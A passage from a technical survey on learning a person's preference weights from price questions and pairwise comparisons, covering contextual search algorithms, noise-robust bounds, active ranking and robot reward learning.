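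Lobel and colleagues have two uses in mind. A doctor picks a dose for a patient with a given age, history and genetic profile, and later sees only whether the dose was too high or too low. An advertising exchange prices a slot and sees only whether it sells. Later papers call the problem contextual search, because each round's direction is the context in which the algorithm must guess.

### What such a question demands

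For preferences, the question becomes "is this option worth at least x to you?" Suppose a firm has a new version of an AI assistant that is safer but less helpful than the one a customer now uses. The list u contains the changes, x is the extra monthly price, and the customer accepts or refuses. The firm can't change what the new version does, so it can choose only the price.

A price shifts the boundary away from the origin, so the answers reveal how large the weights are, whereas a plain comparison reveals only the proportions between them.

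Price questions are harder to answer than comparisons because the customer needs some idea of how much the difference between two versions is worth, in money, minutes or another unit, and not just which one they like better. The questions also get harder as the search goes on, since good guesses lie close to the price at which the customer is indifferent. Customers who suspect that their answers will set future prices may also refuse offers they would gladly take. The guarantees below assume honest answers.

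### Counting bad guesses

No algorithm is guaranteed to find w after a fixed number of these questions. The outside process might supply a million options that differ only in safety before the first one that differs in speed. Lobel and colleagues therefore count only the guesses that miss the option's value by more than ε, over an unlimited number of rounds.

The algorithm never learns which of its guesses were bad, but it can check whether a guess is safe. Over all vectors w in the feasible region, the option's value w·u has a minimum and a maximum, and the difference between them is the region's width along u. If the width is at most ε, any guess between the minimum and maximum is within ε of the true value.

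This is useful for elicitation because the questioner can skip the question whenever the width is small enough. The proof for the paper's best algorithm bounds the number of rounds in which the width is too large, so it also limits how many questions a person has to answer, no matter how many options arrive.

### A hard case that a questioner would choose

The lower bound comes from a simple case. The ball of possible preference vectors contains a cube with sides of length 1/√d. Suppose w lies in this cube and each option scores on only one value dimension, with the dimensions taking turns. An answer about one weight then carries no information about the others, so the algorithm faces d separate searches, each on an interval of length 1/√d. Each search makes on the order of log(1/(ε√d)) bad guesses before the error falls below ε. The total is therefore at least of order

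d · log(1/(ε√d)),

which for small ε grows with d like the counting bound for d unknown numbers. With five dimensions and ε = 0.01, each interval is 0.447 long. Bisection can miss by more than 0.01 five times on each, or 25 times in all. Lobel and colleagues note that it wouldn't help to know the directions in advance, or to receive them in random order.

A questioner who could choose the options would pick these directions. Each weight lies between −1 and 1, so eight halvings narrow it to an interval of 0.0078. After 40 questions, eight for each of the five weights, the questioner can value any option to within 0.009. In practice, the questioner often can't choose the options, because that would require an assistant that gets safer and changes in no other way. All the difficulty in the rest of this section comes from losing that choice.

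### The ellipsoid method

Most early methods for this problem assumed that the directions were drawn at random from a fixed distribution. *Feature-based Dynamic Pricing* (Cohen, Lobel and Paes Leme, 2016) removed that assumption by adapting the ellipsoid method from convex optimization. Its algorithm keeps an ellipsoid, a stretched ball, that contains the feasible region. If the ellipsoid is wide along u, the algorithm guesses the option's value at the centre, so that the answer rules out half of the ellipsoid. It then replaces the remaining half with the smallest ellipsoid that contains it. If the ellipsoid is narrow along u, the algorithm leaves it unchanged.

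In two dimensions, the first ellipsoid is a disc of radius 1. Suppose the true weights are 0.6 for helpfulness and 0.3 for safety, and the first option scores 0.8 and 0.6, so it is worth 0.66. The algorithm guesses that the option is worth 0, and the answer is that it is worth more. The smallest ellipse around the remaining half-disc has its centre at (0.27, 0.20). It extends 0.67 from its centre along u and 1.15 perpendicular to u, which is farther than the disc's radius. Its area is 77% of the disc's, even though the answer ruled out half of the disc.

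This waste grows with the number of dimensions. In d dimensions, each cut is guaranteed to remove only 1 − e^(−1/(2d)) of the volume, which is 22% for two dimensions, 9.5% for five and 2.5% for twenty. Halving the volume can therefore take about 1.4d answers. Reaching precision ε in every direction takes on the order of d·log(d/ε) halvings, so there are at most on the order of d²·log(d/ε) bad guesses.

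### Cutting through the centroid

Rounding the region up to an ellipsoid causes the waste, so a natural alternative is to keep the exact feasible region and cut it through its centroid, or centre of mass. Grünbaum proved in 1960 that, in any number of dimensions, a flat cut through the centroid of a convex body leaves at least 1/e of the volume, about 37%, on each side.

The worst shape is a cone. Its centroid lies 1/(d + 1) of the way from the base to the tip, so slicing through the centroid parallel to the base cuts off a smaller cone with (d/(d + 1))^d of the volume. That fraction is 44% for a triangle and 40% in five dimensions, and it approaches 37% as d grows. Since every answer removes at least 37% of the volume in any dimension, one might expect about d·log(1/ε) bad guesses.

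However, a region can have a tiny volume and still be wide, so volume alone is not enough to tell a useful cut from a useless one. Take a rectangle that is 1 long and 0.01 high, with one weight on each axis. A vertical or horizontal cut through the middle halves the area, but the vertical cut also halves the uncertainty about the first weight, while the horizontal cut only narrows the second weight, which was already known to within 0.01.

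Lobel and colleagues build a worst case from this. Suppose that in five dimensions the feasible region is a spike with a tiny base and a length of 1. The next options all score only on the dimension along the spike. The centroid is a sixth of the way up from the base, and each time the answer is that the option is worth more. Each answer leaves a spike of the same shape, with every edge 5/6 as long as before. This removes 60% of the volume but only 17% of the length, because most of the lost volume comes from shortening edges that were already short. Reducing the length from 1 to below 0.01 takes 26 answers, whereas bisection needs 7.

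After that, an option in a slightly tilted direction and a few more cuts turn the region into a spike with one more short edge, and the process repeats. The stage with k edges produces on the order of k·log(1/ε) bad guesses. The stages add up to at least order d²·log(1/(ε√d)) bad guesses, so in the worst case the centroid method is hardly better than the ellipsoid method.

### Ignoring the thin directions

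Lobel and colleagues' algorithm, Projected Volume, does not count a cut as progress if the region is already narrow in that direction. It keeps the exact feasible region and a list of mutually perpendicular directions along which the region is at most δ wide, where δ is far smaller than ε.

In each round, the algorithm first builds a larger region around the feasible one, which Lobel and colleagues call cylindrification. Along the listed thin directions, the larger region is a box just big enough to hold the feasible region. Its projection onto the remaining directions is the same as the feasible region's. The algorithm uses the option's value at the centroid of the larger region as its guess. It then uses the answer to cut the original feasible region and adds any direction that has become thin to the list.

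Once the spike's four short edges are shorter than δ, its shadow is the line from the base to the tip. The cylinder's centroid is halfway along that line, so each answer halves the line's length, as in ordinary bisection.

The proof tracks the volume of the shadow. Whenever the cylinder is wider than ε along the option's direction, the answer removes at least 1/e² of that volume, or about 13.5%. When a direction joins the list, the shadow loses a dimension, and its volume, now measured in one dimension fewer, can grow by a factor of up to d(d + 1)²/δ. This happens at most d times, and undoing each increase takes on the order of log(d/δ) answers. The total number of bad guesses is therefore at most of order d·log(d/ε), which matches the lower bound except for a factor of about log d.

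| Method | Where it guesses | Volume removed per answer, at least (d = 5) | Bad guesses in the worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ellipsoid | Centre of the ellipsoid | 9.5% | at most order d² log(d/ε) |
| Centroid | Centroid of the feasible region | 37% | at least order d² log(1/(ε√d)) |
| Projected Volume | Centroid of the cylinder | 13.5% of the shadow | at most order d log(d/ε) |

The order of growth is not very informative for small d. With d = 5 and ε = 0.01, the proof gives a limit of roughly 2,000 uncertain rounds, compared with 40 questions for someone who chooses the directions. Real sequences of options probably produce far fewer uncertain rounds than the worst case, but the guarantee is too loose for planning a questionnaire. In three dimensions, the ellipsoid method is even guaranteed to remove more per answer (15%) than Projected Volume is.

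Projected Volume also takes more computation. Finding an exact centroid in many dimensions is #P-hard and infeasible in practice for large d, so Lobel and colleagues estimate it from a random walk through the region. They prove that an estimated centroid is good enough and that the running time is polynomial in d and 1/ε.

### From bad guesses to total error

Counting bad guesses gives a miss of 0.02 the same weight as a miss of 0.9. Most later work adds up the sizes of the errors instead. For d = 1, bisection on an interval of length 1 keeps this total at or below 1 over any number of rounds, because the errors are at most 1/2, then 1/4, then 1/8, and so on.

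Paes Leme and Schneider (2018), in *Contextual Search via Intrinsic Volumes*, proved that the total error also stays bounded in several dimensions. In two dimensions, if the feasible region is long in the direction u, their algorithm cuts it through the middle. This replaces a long stretch of boundary, running to the far end of the region and back, with a short new edge, so the perimeter falls by at least the error of the guess. If the region is thin along u, such a cut barely changes the perimeter, so the algorithm halves the area instead. Perimeter and area start at fixed values and can only fall, which limits the total error. For a unit square, it is at most 8 + 2√2, or about 10.8, however many options arrive. In d dimensions, d measures called intrinsic volumes replace perimeter and area, and the bound on the total error is of order d⁴.

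*Optimal Contextual Pricing and Extensions* (Liu, Paes Leme and Schneider, 2020) reduced this to order d·log d with a simpler method. Before each guess, the algorithm inflates the feasible region on all sides by a margin of between 1/(8d) and 1/(4d) of the region's width along u, then picks the guess that splits the inflated region into two equal volumes. Each answer removes at least a quarter of the inflated volume. In a very thin direction, the margin is much larger than the region, so shrinking the region further there barely reduces the inflated volume. The margin thus has much the same effect as cylindrification, but the algorithm doesn't have to keep a list of thin directions.

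The margin matters a good deal. Liu and colleagues cite results showing that halving the volume without inflation can give a total error of order d² or more. Guessing halfway between the smallest and largest possible values, probably the first rule most people would try, can give a total error that grows exponentially with d.

They also show that if only s of the d weights are nonzero, the total error is at most of order s²·log²d, even though the algorithm doesn't know which weights those are. This looked like a large improvement at the time, but a newer bound for the general case is better unless d is enormous.

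*Contextual Search and Bilateral Trade with a Trace-Square-Root Potential* (Cosson, Fusco and colleagues, 2026) gives that bound, which is 12√d in expectation. It is consistent with the lower bound of order d from Liu and colleagues, because their bound lets every weight range independently from −1 to 1, while the new one keeps the weights in the unit ball. To fit in the ball, the cube from their hard case must shrink to sides of 1/√d, so d separate searches have a total error of order d · 1/√d = √d. The new bound therefore has the best possible order for the ball. Which limit suits a person's weights depends on whether their overall size stays the same when more values are added to the list.

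The algorithm of Cosson and colleagues is also much easier to run. It stores only an estimate of w and a d × d table describing how uncertain the estimate is in each direction, rather than the feasible region, and each round takes on the order of d² arithmetic operations. With four dimensions, the estimate starts at zero and the uncertainty at 0.5 in every direction. For an option that scores only on the first dimension, the algorithm guesses either 0.25 or −0.25 with equal probability. If it guesses 0.25 and the option is worth less, the estimate of the first weight moves to −0.125 and the uncertainty shrinks to 0.375. If the option is worth more, the estimate moves to 0.25 and the uncertainty grows to 0.75, because the value was further from zero than expected.

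With five dimensions, the total error is at most 26.8 in expectation. Dividing by 0.1 shows that at most 268 guesses, on average, can be off by more than 0.1, compared with a bound of about 1,600 from the proof for Projected Volume. But at a precision of 0.001, the same division gives a bound of 26,800, about ten times Projected Volume's, which grows only with the logarithm of 1/ε.

Another drawback for elicitation is that the ellipsoid Cosson and colleagues maintain may not contain the true preference vector, so a small uncertainty along u doesn't prove that the guess is good. The questioner therefore can't safely skip the question, and the person may have to keep answering in every round. This doesn't hurt a seller, who posts a price in every round anyway, but it is a serious burden for someone filling in a questionnaire.

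### When some answers are false

The ellipsoid method, the centroid method and Projected Volume are all as vulnerable to a single wrong answer as ordinary bisection. How much protection is possible depends on what kind of wrong answers occur.

Wrong answers on close calls are the easiest to handle. If a person answers wrongly only when the price is within a small margin of the option's true value, the algorithm can keep the true vector by moving each cut outwards by that margin. Cohen and colleagues designed an ellipsoid method with such "shallow" cuts, and *Optimal Contextual Pricing in Non-Stationary Environments* (2026) reuses it. These cuts remove less volume, and the method works only while the ellipsoid is wide compared with the margin.

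A harsher model allows up to C false answers, at whatever moments do the most damage. Krishnamurthy, Lykouris, Podimata and Schapire opened this line of work with *Contextual Search in the Presence of Adversarial Corruptions* (2020). Their algorithm modifies Projected Volume so that a single answer no longer decides a cut. It collects answers over a whole period, or epoch, and only then computes one cut from them together. Over T rounds, the number of bad guesses is at most of order

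d³ · log(1/ε) · log²T + C · log T · log(1/ε).

*Corruption-Robust Contextual Search through Density Updates* (Paes Leme, Podimata and Schneider, 2022) improves this to order C + d·log(1/ε) and proves that no algorithm can do better. Like probabilistic bisection, its algorithm keeps a density over the possible vectors instead of discarding regions.

With five dimensions, ε = 0.01, 10,000 rounds and 10 false answers, the first term of the older bound alone is about 49,000, ignoring constant factors and using natural logarithms. That is more than the number of rounds, so the bound gives no useful guarantee. The newer bound is about 33. Under it, each false answer adds only a constant number of bad guesses instead of slowing the whole search.

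But C counts all the false answers, and someone who is wrong 20% of the time gives about 2,000 of them in 10,000 rounds. Random false answers deserve a separate analysis because they tend to cancel out, which makes them easier to handle than malicious ones. Liu and colleagues gave the first bound on total error with random false answers that doesn't grow with the number of rounds. The bound was of order d²⁵, which is enormous even for five dimensions, and they asked whether a practical algorithm could have a similar guarantee.

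Sakaue (2026), in *Minimax-Optimal Small-Loss Regret in Online Convex Optimization*, answers the question with a bound of order √d/κ², where κ = 1 − 2q for an error rate of q. The algorithm runs in polynomial time and doesn't need to know κ. A matching lower bound shows that no method can improve on this order. The factor 1/κ² is 2.8 at an error rate of 20% and 25 at 40%, so doubling the error rate from 20% increases the bound ninefold, as much as going from 5 dimensions to 405. The number of answers required by the capacity limit grows with the error rate in nearly the same way. Sakaue's paper and that of Cosson and colleagues both date from November 2026, so other researchers have had little time to check the proofs.

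Sakaue assumes that every answer is right with a probability of at least (1 + κ)/2, however close the guess is to the true value. This covers the constant error rate and anything better. The assumption fails under fading accuracy, because a good algorithm moves its guesses towards the option's value, where the answers are least reliable. Even for d = 1, errors that shrink only at the square-root rate add up to a total that grows roughly like √T, so no bound independent of the number of rounds can hold.

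## Locating preferences with comparisons between existing items

A firm with a hundred products can choose which two to ask a customer to compare, unlike the questioner in the previous section, but it can't make a new product just to ask a better question. This limit hardly matters in one dimension, because binary search over the ordered list of products still works. In two or more dimensions, there may be no pair on the list that splits the remaining possibilities in half.

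### How four items divide a plane

Suppose an assistant offers four preset answer styles, each with a length and a formality between 0 and 10: A at (1, 1), B at (9, 2), C at (4, 9) and D at (5, 4). A person's ideal point is the length and formality they like most, and they prefer whichever style is closer to it. The boundary between preferring A and preferring B is therefore the perpendicular bisector of A and B, the line of points equally far from both. Its equation is 16x₁ + 2x₂ = 83, where x₁ is length and x₂ is formality, and anyone whose ideal point lies to its left prefers A.

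Four styles form six pairs, so there are six bisectors. Six lines can divide a plane into as many as 22 regions, but these six make only 18 because the bisectors of any three styles meet at one point. This happens because a point that is equally far from A and B, and from B and C, is also equally far from A and C. There are four such meeting points, and each reduces the number of regions by one. All ideal points in the same region, or cell, give the same six answers, so each cell corresponds to one ranking of the four styles.

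Four styles can be ranked in 24 orders, so six orders, those with D last, have no cell. D is a compromise between the other three styles and lies inside the triangle they form. The point of a triangle furthest from any given place is always a corner, so nobody whose tastes fit the map can like D least.

A fifth style adds four lines. Each one passes through seven of the 18 cells and cuts them in two, which brings the total to 46 cells, compared with 120 orders. Jamieson and Nowak (2011), in *Active Ranking using Pairwise Comparisons*, use the general rule behind this count. If Q(n, d) is the number of possible rankings of n items in d dimensions, then

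Q(n, d) = Q(n − 1, d) + (n − 1) · Q(n − 1, d − 1),

starting from Q(1, d) = Q(n, 0) = 1. For large n this grows like n^(2d), far more slowly than the number of all orders. Since each answer gives at most one bit, the counts also set a minimum number of comparisons:

| Items | All orders | Rankings possible in a plane | Minimum answers, any order | Minimum answers, plane |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 24 | 18 | 5 | 5 |
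| 5 | 120 | 46 | 7 | 6 |
| 10 | 3,628,800 | 916 | 22 | 10 |
| 100 | about 10¹⁵⁸ | 12,092,026 | 525 | 24 |

The saving depends on having many more items than dimensions. With d + 1 items or fewer, the map rules out no orders.

### Asking the question with the most even split

An obvious strategy, called generalized binary search, is to list the remaining possibilities and ask the question that splits them most evenly. For the four styles, the list starts with 18 rankings. A against B splits them nine to nine, while any pair that includes D splits them twelve to six, because D never comes last. If the person prefers A to B, the best next question is A against D, which leaves four or five rankings. This strategy never needs more than five answers in total, and no strategy can guarantee fewer for 18 possibilities.

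The strategy looks only one step ahead, and finding the best complete plan of questions is NP-complete. Nowak (2009), in *The Geometry of Generalized Binary Search*, gives two conditions that together guarantee looking one step ahead is good enough. When both hold, the number of questions grows only with log N, where N is the number of possibilities, which he calls hypotheses.

One condition is that there must be some way of drawing questions at random so that every hypothesis predicts "yes" about as often as "no". A number c* measures the imbalance that remains under the best such draw, from 0 for none to nearly 1. The other condition is that any two questions must be linked by a chain of questions in which each step changes the predicted answer of at most k hypotheses.

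If no question splits the remaining hypotheses well, the balance condition implies that there is one question to which a large majority predicts "yes" and another to which a large majority predicts "no". Somewhere on the path between them the majority has to switch. It can't switch in steps of k unless some question along the way comes close to an even split, or there are few hypotheses left. Nowak's bound on the number of questions is

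log N / log(1/λ), rounded up, where λ = max{(1 + c*)/2, (k + 1)/(k + 2)}.

With c* = 0 and k = 1, each question removes at least a third of the hypotheses, so 1.71 · log₂ N questions are enough.

A questioner who can invent options meets both conditions in the weights model. Swapping the two options reverses every predicted answer, so c* = 0. If the options change gradually, the predictions of the candidate weight vectors change one at a time, so k = 1. For 1,000 candidates, the upper bound is 18 questions, and no method can guarantee fewer than 10.

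With a fixed list, the steps along the path are large. Among the four styles, even the most similar questions, such as A against B and A against D, have different predicted answers under 5 of the 18 rankings. With k = 5, the bound is 19 questions, although only six comparisons exist. The theorem therefore gives no useful guarantee here, even though the strategy does as well as possible. Short lists are common in practice, and for them simulating the search is better than relying on the theorem.

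For wrong answers, Nowak extends probabilistic bisection to hypotheses, which all start with the same weight. After each answer, the algorithm multiplies the weights of the hypotheses that predicted it by 1 − β and the other weights by β, where β lies between the highest error rate α and one half. It then looks for the question on which the total weight divides most evenly. If two neighbouring questions have large majorities in opposite directions, it picks one of them at random. With c* = 0 and k = 1, the chance of naming the wrong hypothesis after n answers is at most N(1 − λ')ⁿ, where

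λ' = ¼ · (1 − β(1 − α)/(1 − β) − α(1 − β)/β).

For 1,000 candidates, a 20% error rate and β = 1/3, this guarantees 95% reliability after 194 answers. Nowak's bound for majority voting on each question requires about 1,190. The capacity limit from the first section is much lower, at about 36 answers. The analysis assumes that every error rate stays below one half by a fixed margin, which fails when accuracy fades toward chance.

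### Ranking many items with few comparisons

Listing all 12 million rankings of 100 items is impractical, and with more dimensions it is impossible. Jamieson and Nowak's algorithm instead takes the items in random order and inserts each one into the ranking so far. Before each question, it checks whether the pair's bisector crosses the cell left by the earlier answers. If the bisector misses the cell, everyone in the cell would give the same answer, so the algorithm fills it in and skips the question.

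Earlier answers soon determine the answers to most new comparisons. When the fifth style is added, its four bisectors cross the 18 existing cells 28 times in total, so an average cell leaves about 1.6 of the four comparisons open. In d dimensions with k items already ranked, a new bisector crosses a share of the cells of order d/k². The next item brings k new comparisons, of which about d/k are open, so ranking n items takes a total of order d·log n questions.

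Jamieson and Nowak state this as a theorem about the average number of comparisons. They assume that the questioner knows every item's position, the items have no special alignment, all answers are truthful and fit the map, and every possible ranking is equally likely. If some rankings are up to c times as likely as they would be under that last assumption, the bound is multiplied by c.

However, the proof has a gap because it assumes that if all rankings of the full list are equally likely, then so are all rankings of a random part of it. Four items on a line have seven possible rankings, and the proof's reasoning gives an average of 1 + 1 + 0.75 = 2.75 comparisons. But identifying one of seven equally likely rankings takes at least log₂ 7 ≈ 2.81 comparisons on average. The assumption fails because a person is more likely to be in a cell that contains many of the final rankings, and new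 bisectors are also more likely to cross such cells. For well-spread items, this probably changes only the constant. In simulations with 100 random items and between 1 and 100 dimensions, the algorithm never needed more than twice the minimum.

This result holds only on average. Jamieson and Nowak place n items along a parabola so that one cell has n − 1 sides, each corresponding to a comparison between two items. For a person in that cell, any method must ask all n − 1 comparisons, because skipping any of them would leave a second ranking possible.

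Choosing pairs at random requires many more answers. To determine a ranking, the answers must include every comparison that forms a side of the person's cell, and a cell has at least d sides. If m pairs are drawn from all N pairs, the probability that they include d particular ones is about (m/N)^d. For 100 items in a plane, a 50% chance of determining the ranking therefore requires at least 3,500 of the 4,950 pairs. This slightly overstates the disadvantage of random questions, because most of the answers go towards separating neighbouring items that the person likes almost equally. An approximate ranking needs far fewer answers.

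Someone who misjudges a pair may do so every time, in which case repeating the question doesn't help. Jamieson and Nowak's algorithm instead decides between i and j by asking for comparisons of i with k and k with j, for many other items k. If the two answers place k between i and j, they count as a vote for the order they imply. Items that actually rank outside that range add votes that cancel out on average. The method can't order two items with too few others between them, so it skips some items.

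They tested this on human similarity judgments of 100 sonar sounds, using each sound in turn as the reference point. With a two-dimensional map, the algorithm requested 14.5% of the comparisons and got 31% of all pairs wrong. But even with all the data, the map disagreed with 23% of the human judgments. More questions could remove at most eight points of that error, so a better map would probably help more.

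### Searching for the ideal point itself

Canal, Massimino and colleagues (2019), in *Active embedding search via noisy paired comparisons*, estimate the ideal point instead of a ranking. They assume that a person at w chooses item p over item q with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−k_pq · (|w − q|² − |w − p|²))),

where k_pq, the reliability of the answers, may differ from pair to pair. This is the Bradley–Terry formula with a rounded peak, so accuracy fades near the bisector. After each answer, the algorithm updates a posterior over all possible ideal points.

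With answers like these, an even split is no longer enough to make a good question. Two nearly identical dishes divide the predictions evenly, but only because everyone is guessing. Canal and colleagues compare three rules for choosing the next pair:

- InfoGain picks the pair whose answer is expected to reduce the entropy of the posterior most. It subtracts the uncertainty that would remain if the ideal point were known, so the two identical dishes score close to zero.
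- EPMV (equiprobable, max-variance) looks for a pair whose two answers are about equally likely and whose bisector cuts across the direction in which the posterior is widest.
- MCMV (mean-cut, max-variance) also cuts across the widest direction, but through the posterior mean, which is faster to compute. As with the centroid cuts of the previous section, at least 37% of the probability lies on each side.

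InfoGain and EPMV evaluate every candidate pair against a large sample of possible ideal points, whereas MCMV uses the sample once, to compute a mean and a table of variances. The difference matters because a list of 10,000 items has almost 50 million pairs. Even so, the implementation considers only a random subset of pairs in each round.

The guarantee covers EPMV when the questioner can generate any pair. Let ε be the target for the posterior's volume, measured as a typical variance per dimension. The expected number of answers is then at most of order

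d · log(1/ε) + d² · log(1/ε) / (ε · k_min²),

where k_min is a lower limit on how sharply answers change across a bisector. Without noise the second term disappears, and the order is the best possible. With noise the second term dominates. Since ε is a variance, a typical width of r corresponds to ε = r², and the number of answers grows roughly like 1/r², the same price that fading accuracy imposes in one dimension.

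As in the previous section, a small volume does not guarantee a small error. Cutting across the widest direction should help, but Canal and colleagues leave the proof to future work. The guarantee also does not extend to a fixed list of items, which may not contain a pair that meets EPMV's criteria.

Their experiments use a fixed list of 10,000 foods, mapped using 958,479 judgments of which foods are similar. They placed simulated people on the map at random and asked each up to 80 questions. In four dimensions, EPMV and MCMV came about as close to the true ideal point as InfoGain and clearly closer than random pairs. They also ranked random sets of 15 foods more accurately. The order of the methods stayed the same when the simulated errors followed a different formula from the one the algorithms assumed.

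Random pairs combined with a posterior did better than two older methods, one adapted from Jamieson and Nowak's algorithm, that choose pairs carefully but ignore noise when choosing. So a good part of the gain seems to come from interpreting noisy answers properly rather than from choosing the questions. It is less clear whether the results carry over to people's preferences, because the data record which foods people find similar, and someone who likes one curry may be tired of all the others.

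### Lists with no good question

On some lists, every question is nearly useless, even if the person answers truthfully and the questioner adapts to the answers. The usual example comes from Dasgupta's *Coarse sample complexity bounds for active learning*. Put 100 items evenly around a circle and suppose a person accepts everything on one side of some straight line. The line may cut off just one item, or it may miss the circle altogether. Each accepted item then rules out only the line that would cut off that item, so it can take 100 questions to find the rejected item or establish that there is none. If ε is the share of items that the learner may get wrong, the learner needs about 1/ε questions instead of log(1/ε).

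This example uses questions about single items. Comparisons in the weights model have boundaries through the origin, which are easier to learn, but a fixed list of pairs can bring the problem back. If every available pair compares the current product with an alternative that costs exactly one euro more, the price difference acts as a constant. The boundary among the remaining features then need not pass through the origin, and those features can lie on a circle.

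The 1/ε lower bound on the number of questions is less discouraging than it looks. *The true sample complexity of active learning* argues that such bounds need careful reading, and that adaptive questions often give an exponential improvement in the limit. If the line cuts off a tenth of the circle, about ten random questions should turn up a rejected item. Bisection can then find both ends of the rejected stretch, and further precision takes few extra questions. A questionnaire needs a question for almost every item only if it must rule out rare dislikes completely.

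### Predicting choices and recovering weights

How much a poor list hurts also depends on what the answers are for. *Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries* (Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik, 2024) separates two goals for the weights model, with d nonnegative weights that add up to one: predicting which of two new options the person prefers, and recovering the weights themselves. It also distinguishes passive learning, where pairs come from an unknown source, from active learning, where the questioner constructs each pair.

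If answers are truthful and future pairs come from the same source, on the order of d/ε answers, up to logarithmic factors, are enough for a passive learner to bring its share of wrong predictions below ε. It can still be impossible to recover the weights from those answers. Suppose that in every pair one assistant is both safer and faster than the other. Everyone picks the better one, whatever their weights, so the learner can predict every later choice from this source but can't find out how people would trade safety for speed, however many answers it gets.

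Ge and colleagues state the impossibility for every error tolerance below one, but their proof covers only tolerances below one half. The full claim is false for two weights, because if you guess one half for each, the squared error never exceeds one half. The main point still holds, and it also applies to an adaptive questioner with a fixed list, because if no pair on the list involves a trade-off, the questioner can't ask about one.

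When answers are noisy and the source supplies only nearly tied pairs, the answers are almost random and even prediction fails. Ge and colleagues conclude from this that an exponential number of answers is needed, but their argument allows pairs arbitrarily close to tied, so no finite number is enough. As in one dimension, mistakes about near-ties do the person little harm.

Noise of a known form helps recover the weights. If the safer and faster assistant wins 80% of the time, the Bradley–Terry formula converts that rate into a difference in utility. A perfectly consistent person would choose that assistant every time, which would show only that they prefer it, not by how much. Ge and colleagues build on a result by Zhu and others that the error falls like √(d/n) after n answers in d dimensions, if the pairs vary enough in every direction. The estimate depends heavily on having the right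 formula, because all the information about strength of preference comes from how often people choose the option they value less.

An active questioner who gets truthful answers can run a binary search on one coordinate after another. Finding d weights to within a distance ε takes on the order of d·log(√d/ε) answers. For five weights and ε = 0.01, 32 answers are enough. The method in *Coordinate-wise Polyhedral Method for Eliciting Multivariate Linear Utility and Univariate Nonlinear Utility* (2026) also designs its own pairs and assumes error-free answers. The paper credits Bertsimas and O'Hair with an earlier variant that tolerates a limited number of inconsistent answers.

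With noisy answers, Ge and colleagues repeat each question and take the majority, stopping on a coordinate when the vote is too close. They claim a large advantage over passive learning, but their formula for the total number of answers omits a factor that their proof includes, the number of different questions. For Bradley–Terry noise, the corrected total is of order d²/ε², times logarithmic factors, while the passive bound for well-spread pairs is lower, of order d/ε². With five weights, a precision of 0.1 and a person who recognizes even the largest possible difference only 73% of the time, the proof for active learning requires almost 150,000 repetitions of each question. The advantage of active learning has therefore been proven only for truthful answers and for sources of pairs that hide the trade-offs.

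A firm with a fixed list of products may only need to predict how a customer ranks them. It can do this once the answers single out one cell, even though the ideal point could be anywhere in that cell. The exact position matters when a new product arrives, because each bisector between the new product and an existing one leaves a comparison open if it crosses the cell. With 100 existing products in a plane, an average of only 0.04 of these bisectors cross each cell, so the firm can usually rank the new product without asking another question. That average counts every cell equally, and customers in large cells will have to answer more often.

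## Learning a robot's reward function from pairwise choices

A robot that clears plates from a kitchen table has to learn how fast to move and how far to stay from the furniture. Guiding the arm through the right movement by hand is hard work for its owner, so the robot shows two clips and asks which is better. Roboticists call each movement a trajectory and the formula that scores trajectories a reward function. They usually assume the weights model, in which a trajectory's reward is ω·Φ, where Φ lists its features, such as speed and distance to obstacles, and ω is the person's preference vector.

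Unlike a firm with a fixed list of products, the robot can compute new trajectories for every question. But it can't combine features at will, because a car that brakes late also gets closer to the car in front. In *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017) construct pairs of trajectories that obey the robot's dynamics. In a simulated driving task, their method approached the desired reward faster than methods that didn't choose their questions or didn't construct new trajectories, and they then tested it with people.

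### One answer and two features

Suppose only speed and clearance from obstacles matter, and clip A is one unit faster than clip B but passes one unit closer to an obstacle. For simplicity, suppose also that there are only four possible weight vectors, all equally likely. For each vector, the logistic choice model gives the chance that a person with those weights would choose A. If the person picks B, Bayes' rule multiplies each vector's probability by the chance that someone with those weights would choose B, then rescales the results to add up to one.

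| Weights (speed, clearance) | Before | Chance of choosing A | After the person picks B |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0) | 25% | 95% | 2% |
| (2, 1) | 25% | 73% | 13% |
| (1, 2) | 25% | 27% | 37% |
| (0, 3) | 25% | 5% | 48% |

The average weights move from (1.5, 1.5) to (0.7, 2.3). The person might still care only about speed, since someone who does would pick B by mistake one time in twenty. Real systems allow a continuum of weight vectors and represent the posterior by a random sample from it.

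As in generalized binary search, the robot looks only one question ahead and picks the pair with the best score. The methods differ mainly in how they calculate that score.

### Volume removal and the identical pair

Sadigh and colleagues choose the pair whose answer should remove the most volume from the posterior. Before the answer, the posterior has a total mass of 1. If the person picks A, the update multiplies the mass at each weight vector by its chance of choosing A, which leaves a total of p, the average chance of choosing A. The answer B leaves 1 − p. The expected loss of mass before rescaling is therefore

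p(1 − p) + (1 − p)p = 2p(1 − p),

which is largest when p is one half.

Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, point out that two identical trajectories reach this maximum. Every weight vector then gives A a 50% chance, so either answer halves the mass everywhere. Half of the volume is gone, but the posterior has the same shape as before, and rescaling restores it exactly. (One line of the printed proof squares the predictions before averaging them, whereas the rule averages first, but the conclusion holds either way.)

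Volume removal worked in practice because the search for its optimal pair usually stopped at a different, more useful one. Even so, the method tends to produce pairs that people can barely tell apart, such as a speed of 4.9 metres per second and one of 5.1.

Bıyık and colleagues score pairs by mutual information instead, the rule that Canal and colleagues call InfoGain. For an answer q, the score is

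I(ω; q) = H(q) − E_ω[H(q | ω)].

The first term is the robot's uncertainty about the answer. The second is the uncertainty that would remain, on average, if the robot knew the weights, which reflects how hard the question is for the person. A good question therefore has an answer that the robot can't predict but the person can give with confidence. For the four weight vectors above, three pairs with the same volume removal score differ a lot in information:

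| A minus B (speed, clearance) | Volume removed | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.5 | 0 bits |
| (1, −1) | 0.5 | 0.44 bits |
| (2, −2) | 0.5 | 0.72 bits |

Another remedy is to let people answer "about equal". In the version that Bıyık and colleagues tested, a person facing two identical clips gives this answer 46% of the time. The identical pair then no longer scores highest under volume removal, but it still scores 0.642, close to the upper limit of 0.667 for any pair.

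They simulated 100 random weight vectors in each of four settings, including driving and a robot that tosses objects into baskets. Choosing questions by mutual information led to faster learning than volume removal in all four, with or without the extra answer. The simulated users also made fewer mistakes than with volume removal, especially on early questions, but only slightly fewer than with random pairs.

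### What people thought of the questions

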